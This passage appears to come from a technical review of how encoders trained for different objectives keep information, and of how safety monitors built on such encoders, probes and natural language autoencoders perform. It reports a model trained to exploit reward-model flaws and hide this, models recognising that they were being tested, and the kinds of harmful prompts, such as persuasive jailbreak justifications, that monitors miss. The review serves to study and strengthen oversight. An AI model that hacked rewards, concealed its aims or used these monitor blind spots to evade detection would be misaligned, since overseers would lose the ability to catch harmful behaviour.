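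Some features were active almost only in one model. Those specific to DINOv2 responded to lines running towards a vanishing point, to depth, or to scenes angled to the left or right. Some SigLIP features responded both to a thing and to its written name. These differences fit the training targets, since predicting a hidden patch requires information about the layout of a scene, and a caption often repeats words that appear in the picture. But the models also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

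In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained separate autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the paving of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to crashes, whether in photographs of cars and planes or in cartoons. They found no reliable match for either feature in DINOv2, where the closest feature to "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps.

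Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to language supervision, which is plausible because captions often name countries and events. But they compared the features by inspecting images by hand, and separate autoencoders can find different features even in the same network. DINOv2 might still hold the information in a combination of features. A linear probe for Brazilian scenes would test that more directly.

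In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi and Rivaz (2025) report that features in a dictionary shared by DINO and CLIP often correspond to similar concepts in both models. Part of this agreement is built in, because their method makes the models select the same features for each input. When Ognev and colleagues applied the method to their four language models, the variance explained fell from 73 per cent with joint selection to 61 per cent when each model selected its own features. For Gemma, it fell from 63 to 25 per cent. Vision models may not show the same drop, but it shows why each encoder needs to be tested on its own.

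*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* makes the widest comparison, covering contrastive text and image encoders, other image models and next-token language models. It trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each and measures neighbour overlap on photographs and their captions. Overlap was usually higher for the sparse features than for the original representations, especially between models with different objectives or kinds of input. Masked autoencoders had unusually low overlap with other models in their original representations, but much higher overlap in their sparse features.

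Sparse features can agree more across networks because they remove differences in how each network arranges its directions. Suppose one network represents "dog" and "grass" with directions at right angles, and another with directions 45 degrees apart. A picture of only a dog and a picture of only grass have a cosine similarity of 0 in the first network and 0.71 in the second. A good autoencoder gives "dog" and "grass" separate features in both networks, so this difference disappears. Something similar could help explain why networks sometimes agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

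This is some of the best evidence that part of the difference between objectives is in how representations arrange information rather than which information they keep. A more direct test in the paper matched features one to one and found a correlation thousands of standard deviations above chance. With so many inputs, even a modest correlation can be that far above chance, so the result shows that the two sets of features are not independent, but not that most features have a counterpart.

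Comparing a language model with a contrastive text encoder built from it would be a cleaner test, because both start with the same features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) comes close. It trains autoencoders on two large text-embedding models, one of them a Llama derivative, and tests whether features persist across dictionaries of different sizes and training data. It does not compare these features with those of the underlying language models. None of these studies takes a labelled autoencoder from a next-token model and runs it on a contrastive encoder, either unchanged or after mapping between the two models' representations.

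Sparse features may also be the wrong units to compare. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers believed, and estimates that about 90 per cent of those examined in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Comparing neurons would avoid the disagreement between autoencoders, although neurons in separate networks would still need matching. Cammarata also made almost every neuron in the last layer of an old image classifier interpretable by improving its architecture, without changing its size or training data. A fair test of objectives would therefore need to keep the architecture fixed too.

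There is moderate evidence that contrastive and predictive encoders share many broad features, but only weak evidence that any particular feature is missing from one of them. Researchers have barely tested whether explanations found under one objective hold under another. It is unclear how to test this, because strengthening a feature in a language model changes the text it writes, while in an embedding model it changes which texts count as similar. Researchers would first have to decide which changes in the two outputs count as the same effect.

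## Monitors built on an encoder trained for another purpose

A safety monitor only has to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful, with few enough misses and false alarms to be useful. It doesn't need a full explanation of the network it monitors. Engineers usually build the monitor on an existing encoder that was trained for a different objective, so the encoder's representations may lack the property or hold it in a form that is hard to detect.

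### Three ways to reuse an encoder

One design puts a small classifier on a separate encoder that processes the same text or images as the monitored model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) describes such a monitor for harmful prompts, built on the public sentence-embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2. A sentence encoder can lose a negation or a number if matching its training pairs did not require that detail. But the monitor needs only the text, so engineers can use it with any model.

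For the same reason, it cannot detect anything that does not show in the text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores job applications. An outside reader can tell that an application mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the model's score depends on it.

Another type of monitor is a probe fitted to one version of a model and reused on later versions. Chan and colleagues, for example, trained a news-topic classifier on a language model and applied it unchanged after reward tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) and Fel and colleagues both report that further training can make a fixed probe unreliable while a newly fitted one still detects the property. Even when an update keeps inputs in the same order, it can change the distances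 between them, so the old alarm threshold may no longer work.

A monitor can also be a second model that takes the first model's activations as input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind built for Anthropic's Claude models. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

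### A reader that starts as a copy

Both parts of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the watched model, so they begin with the features it learned. This avoids much of the mismatch that would occur if they came from a model with a different training history.

The copied describing model at first produced nonsense, because it receives the activation at its input, in place of a word, and had never processed a mid-layer activation there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both copies on activations paired with summaries of the text that produced them, after which the rebuilt activations explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate rebuilding raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent. As with sparse autoencoders, a faint property may lie in the part of the activation that is not rebuilt.

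The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

The method can still find things that a reader of the text would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. This flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The percentages are useful only for comparison, since the number of tokens is arbitrary.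 In one test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's own words did.

In another experiment, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this. Part of the training text described an invented academic paper about those flaws. Auditors with the autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did not reliably help. The autoencoder, however, started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights held knowledge of the invented paper. That knowledge helps an auditor find the problem, but it makes the autoencoder's descriptions weaker evidence of what the activations contained. Fel and colleagues raise the same concern about such descriptions.

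The layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network did not.

### The lowest error a frozen representation allows

When the encoder is frozen, the information in its representation limits every classifier that engineers could put on top. Let $S$ be a yes-or-no property, with both answers equally common, and let $Z$ be the representation that the monitor reads. The monitor makes a guess $\hat S$ and is wrong with probability $e$. The limit follows in three steps:

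1. Before reading $Z$, the uncertainty about $S$ is 1 bit. Afterwards it is $H(S \mid Z) = 1 - I(S;Z)$.
2. The monitor computes its guess from $Z$, so by the data processing inequality the guess cannot tell us more about $S$ than $Z$ does. Hence $H(S \mid \hat S) \ge H(S \mid Z)$.
3. Let $E$ be 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. For anyone who knows the guess, learning $E$ amounts to learning $S$, so $H(S \mid \hat S) = H(E \mid \hat S)$. This is at most $H(E)$, which equals $h(e)$, where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the binary entropy.

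Together these give

$$h(e) \ge 1 - I(S;Z),$$

a special case of a result known as Fano's inequality.

| Bits kept about the property | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0% |

With 0.1 bits of information about the label, any classifier will be wrong at least about 32 per cent of the time, regardless of its size or the number of labels it learns from. A classifier of limited power may be wrong more often.

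Two representations can hold the same number of bits about whether an input is dangerous, yet one can make a more useful monitor. Suppose the first classifies 68 per cent of dangerous inputs and 68 per cent of safe ones correctly. It holds 0.1 bits, and a monitor that uses it catches 68 per cent of dangerous inputs but also flags 32 per cent of safe ones. The second shows with certainty whether an input is dangerous for a random tenth of inputs and gives no information about the rest. It also holds 0.1 bits, and its best error rate is 45 per cent, but a monitor that uses it can catch a tenth of dangerous inputs with no false alarms. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the second monitor is probably better.

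The error rate is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects a rare property. If 1 per cent of inputs are dangerous, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. A better comparison is how many dangerous inputs each monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate.

The inequality also lets us use a classifier's success to estimate the minimum information the encoder has kept. If a classifier has a 10 per cent error rate on new, balanced data, the representation holds at least $1 - h(0.1)$, or 0.53 bits, of information about the label. A classifier's failure doesn't set an upper limit on how much information the representation holds.

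### When a different layer or more training helps

Fine-tuning the encoder can lift the limit because it changes $Z$. The new limit is the information about $S$ in the input itself, $I(S;X)$. But fine-tuning adds the property only if the new training examples require it. In the toy case with three bits, more training on pairs that share only $A$ would not train the encoder to keep $B$.

Reading an earlier layer can also help, because later layers may have lost the property. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found mostly colours and simple patterns in CLIP's earlier layers, objects in the middle ones and whole scenes in the later ones. A monitor for a small visual detail might therefore do better on an early layer, although it might need a stronger classifier.

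Neither remedy works if the information never reaches the encoder. If software shrinks a photograph until a warning sign is unreadable, no layer contains the words on the sign.

### Images that CLIP encodes almost alike

CLIP is the best-documented case of a borrowed encoder limiting the systems built on it. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. They called these *CLIP-blind pairs*. A person can often see the difference easily. For example, a dog may face left in one image and right in the other.

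Tong and colleagues wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs and gave credit for a pair only if a system answered both questions correctly. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Among the vision-language models of the time, which combine an image encoder with a language model, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Tong and colleagues then sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP models of several sizes. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two types, "colour and appearance" and "state and condition". LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two systems built on CLIP, had scores across the nine types that correlated with CLIP's at more than 0.7. Tong and colleagues took this as a sign that the systems inherit CLIP's weaknesses.

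The correlation is based on only nine points, and some types of question may be hard for any system. The high cosine similarity is also weak evidence that information was lost, since vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can still differ substantially.

A more direct test is to keep the encoder fixed and change what uses its output. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, did this with photographs of the same two objects in different positions, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP compares images with captions using one pooled vector for each image. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same frozen encoder, but its language model receives 576 vectors, one for each image patch.

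| System | What it reads from CLIP | Both images in a left/right pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pooled vector | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | All patches | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by a cheaper method | All patches | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by the same cheaper method | Pooled vector | 8.7% |
| Random guessing | Nothing | 25% |

A score on pairs far below random guessing suggests that a model cannot tell the two images apart. Such a model chooses the same caption for both images and always gets exactly one right, so it scores 50 per cent on single images and zero on pairs. CLIP scored 49 per cent on single images.

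The encoder had therefore kept the positions, but mostly outside the vector that CLIP uses for comparison. This fits the earlier evidence that contrastive training discards the most information near the point where the loss applies. A monitor's error bound depends on which vectors it reads, and switching from the pooled vector to the patches can lower that bound without changing the encoder. Reading the patches still leaves many errors. On a caption-matching version of the questions about CLIP-blind pairs, LLaVA-1.5, which reads the patches, scored 36 per cent, while CLIP scored 14 per cent.

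Li, Koh and Du also fine-tuned CLIP's other parts on LLaVA's training data while keeping the image encoder frozen. Left/right scores stayed near zero, even when they used captions with "left" and "right" swapped as negatives. Unfreezing the image encoder of SigLIP, a similar model, did not help either. But when they turned all of LLaVA into a contrastive encoder, it still did better than CLIP in the same kind of comparison. The contrastive loss alone therefore does not explain CLIP's failure, which is what the third view would predict.

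Fine-tuning can work if the objective is more suitable. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP using a model that generates images from CLIP's representations, and reports higher average scores on the nine types of difference for several versions of CLIP.

### Information that the language model does not use

Several later studies attribute more of the errors to the language model. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied wrong answers to questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each error, they tested whether a probe could find both the object and its correct attribute in the model's representations of the image.

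The probe takes the representation of an image patch at each layer of the language model and applies the model's own output step, which normally ranks possible next words. If the question is about a yellow car, the probe checks whether "yellow" ranks above other colours in the patches that show the car. These patches come before the question in the input, so their representations can contain only information about the image.

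The probe found the necessary evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's. Since a probe can be right by luck or through a misleading clue, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower limits for these figures, which were 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. To do this, they added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found nothing. They used that rate as a cautious estimate of how often it finds nothing when the evidence is truly absent. The lower limits hold only if the estimate is cautious enough.

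An intervention gave the diagnosis some support. Increasing the language model's attention to the object corrected 25 per cent of the errors in which the probe had found evidence, and 12 per cent of the others.

These results are compatible with those of Tong and colleagues, because the two studies covered different properties. Colour was one of the few properties that larger CLIP models handled better. Veikherman and colleagues did not test orientation or viewpoint, which the encoder is more likely to lose.

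*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to recover the coordinates of objects plotted in charts. In three models, the probes reached 100 per cent accuracy on the image encoder but were less accurate on the language model's layers. The encoder had kept the coordinates, but passing them to the language model made them harder to recover. Simple charts are much easier than crowded photographs, so this does not show that image encoders keep every position.

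*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) selected 83 cases in which altering the image hardly changed the output of one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. A linear probe on the image encoders of six vision-language models distinguished altered images from the originals with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, while the models' answers changed far less often. This is weaker evidence, because a probe can detect that an image has changed without detecting the fact needed to answer the question.

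A capable language model can also partly compensate for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced how much context each image patch's representation carried from the rest of the picture in three CLIP-based systems. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. It can combine details from many patches, but it cannot restore a detail that no patch contains.

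A monitor that answers questions about images can fail in its encoder or in its language model. If a probe on the encoder can detect the monitored property, a small classifier attached there may do better than the full system. If no probe can detect it in any layer of the encoder, improving the language model will not help.

### Embedding monitors and probes at the same false-alarm rate

In practice, a text monitor is often either a classifier on a separate embedding model or a probe on the monitored model. One could expect the probe to perform better, because the monitored model is usually much larger and its activations may capture the request's meaning more fully.

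Mishra and colleagues compared embedding classifiers with probes on 15 language models. The test set held 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded to be misleading on the surface. For example, some harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, and some harmless ones contained violent-sounding words, as in a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. The embedding classifiers used all-mpnet-base-v2 and learned from the same labelled prompts as the probes. An even simpler baseline used only weighted counts of words and word pairs.

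For a fair comparison, each threshold was set so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the watched model refused, typically 4.5 per cent. The table gives medians across the 15 models for monitors trained on 2,000 examples of each class, with the probes reading the last token of the user's request. Latent Guard is an earlier monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 is a separate safety model that needed no further training.

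| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Word counts | 24% |
| Latent Guard | 24% |
| Linear probe | 32% |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 33% |
| Small neural network as probe | 36% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

The probes and the embedding classifiers performed about equally well, and neither clearly beat the model's own refusals. With 500 examples per class, the embedding classifier was slightly ahead. Simple probes at this position extracted little more information about the requests than classifiers got from a general-purpose sentence encoder, though the monitored models may have represented more.

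Probes did better on some kinds of prompt. In all 15 models, a linear probe with 2,000 examples per class ranked harmful requests with a persuasive justification better than the embedding classifier did. Probes were also much better at not flagging harmless requests that sounded violent. But at a threshold chosen for these violent-sounding requests, the linear probe flagged 59 per cent of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training.

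Latent Guard did better when it read the last token before the reply, catching 44 per cent of harmful prompts there even when it had learned from only 100 examples of each class. At this position, however, it mostly detects whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one of two models refused and the other answered. A score that depends only on the text cannot predict both models' refusals on these prompts, so it gets 0 on their measure of how closely a score follows its own model's decisions. Latent Guard got 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply, compared with 0.49 for the model's estimated probability of opening with a refusal.

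Much of the apparent gain also came from the method of counting refusals, which searched replies for standard phrases and so missed refusals worded differently. In a sample of 135 replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help.

The comparison covers fairly simple probes, two token positions and models of up to 32 billion parameters. A probe that combines many positions might do better. Still, the comparison gives engineers little reason to assume that a harm detector works better when it has access to activations.

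### Whether a separate encoder makes different mistakes

One argument for deliberately choosing a mismatched encoder is that an input that misleads the watched model may not mislead a monitor that learned from a different objective and different data. A monitor that fails on the same inputs as the model adds little, even if it is accurate on average. A separate encoder also stays the same while the watched model trains, so training can change the text that the model writes but not how the monitor represents a given text.

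CLIP-blind pairs illustrate the benefit, since Tong and colleagues could find them only because DINOv2 separates images that CLIP places together. They also gave LLaVA both encoders. Increasing DINOv2's share in a weighted sum of the two encoders' features improved answers about visual details up to a point, but made the system worse at following instructions. Alternating the two encoders' vectors in the input improved visual accuracy without harming instruction following. Keeping the vectors separate preserves all the information from both encoders, some of which a sum can hide.

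For harmful text, the evidence that the monitor is independent of the monitored model is weaker. Llama Guard 3 has no access to the monitored model, so its score cannot depend on that model's decisions. But the requests it flags overlap heavily with those the model refuses, because openly harmful requests tend to trigger both a flag and a refusal.

A rough calculation from the medians in Mishra and colleagues shows how much this matters. The model refuses 32 per cent of the harmful prompts and answers the other 68 per cent. Llama Guard catches 40 per cent of all harmful prompts. If its hits were independent of the refusals, it would also catch 40 per cent of those the model answers, and the two together would stop about 59 per cent. In fact it catches only 19 per cent of them, so together they stop about 45 per cent. Latent Guard, reading just before the reply, catches 18 per cent of the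 answered prompts, which gives a total of 44 per cent. **A monitor can be independent of the model's decision and still miss the same inputs.**

Llama Guard and Latent Guard both missed many harmful requests that came with persuasive justifications. Of 750 such requests, Qwen3-8B answered 568 that neither monitor flagged. The figure was 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 366 for Llama-3-8B.

One separate reader, Jev, did much better. This commercial service answers yes-or-no questions about a text with a probability. It caught 67 per cent of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate, and 52 per cent of those that the watched models had answered. This is the best support here for using a separate reader. But Jev's developer built it to make decisions of this kind and has not published its size or training data, so the result may reflect greater ability more than different training. Jev is also not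 an example of a small classifier on a borrowed encoder.

### A test before deployment

Almost any monitor can look good when it is tested on prompts like those in its training data. On such prompts, every monitor that Mishra and colleagues trained, including the one based on word counts, ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones at least 96 per cent of the time. A better test has five parts.

1. **Use matched pairs that differ only in the property.** For harmful requests, one can put the same jailbreak wording around a harmful request and a harmless one. On prompts of this kind, the share of harmful prompts that Latent Guard missed and the share of harmless ones that it flagged added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, where flagging at random gives 1. Llama Guard's total was 0.50. The pairs should not share any template or source with the training data.

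2. **Try a linear reader and a stronger one.** Fel and colleagues found that two methods for removing a concept from an image encoder left it readable to a quadratic classifier, which can also use products of activations.

3. **Test several layers, and both pooled and separate vectors.** A failure on the final pooled vector says little about the rest of the encoder, as the left/right photographs showed. The engineer should choose the layer on one set of pairs and report the result on another, because the best of many layers will look good partly by chance.

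4. **Run the same test on an untrained encoder with the same architecture.** Liang and colleagues' probes did far better than chance on networks with random weights. If the trained encoder is no better than an untrained one, its training has added nothing that the monitor can use. For text, a word-count classifier is another useful baseline, since it shows how far the wording alone gives the answer away.

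5. **Repeat the test after every update to either model.** The engineer should run the old monitor unchanged, with its old threshold, and then fit a new one on the same pairs.

Setting the threshold takes a lot of data, especially when the false-alarm rate must be low. The comparison by Mishra and colleagues set the threshold for a typical model using about 24 false alarms among 536 harmless prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the same prompts would give about half a false alarm on average, which is too few to set a threshold.

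The pattern of results suggests what to change.

| Result | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking is still good, but the false-alarm rate has changed | Distances or overall scale have changed | Reset the threshold |
| The old monitor fails and a new linear one works | The property has moved to another direction | Refit the monitor |
| Only the stronger reader works | The property is present but not linearly readable | Use the stronger reader |
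| The last layer fails and an earlier one works | Later layers have dropped or obscured the property | Read the earlier layer |
| Every reader fails at every layer | The encoder has lost the property, or it is very hard to read | Fine-tune the encoder or choose another |
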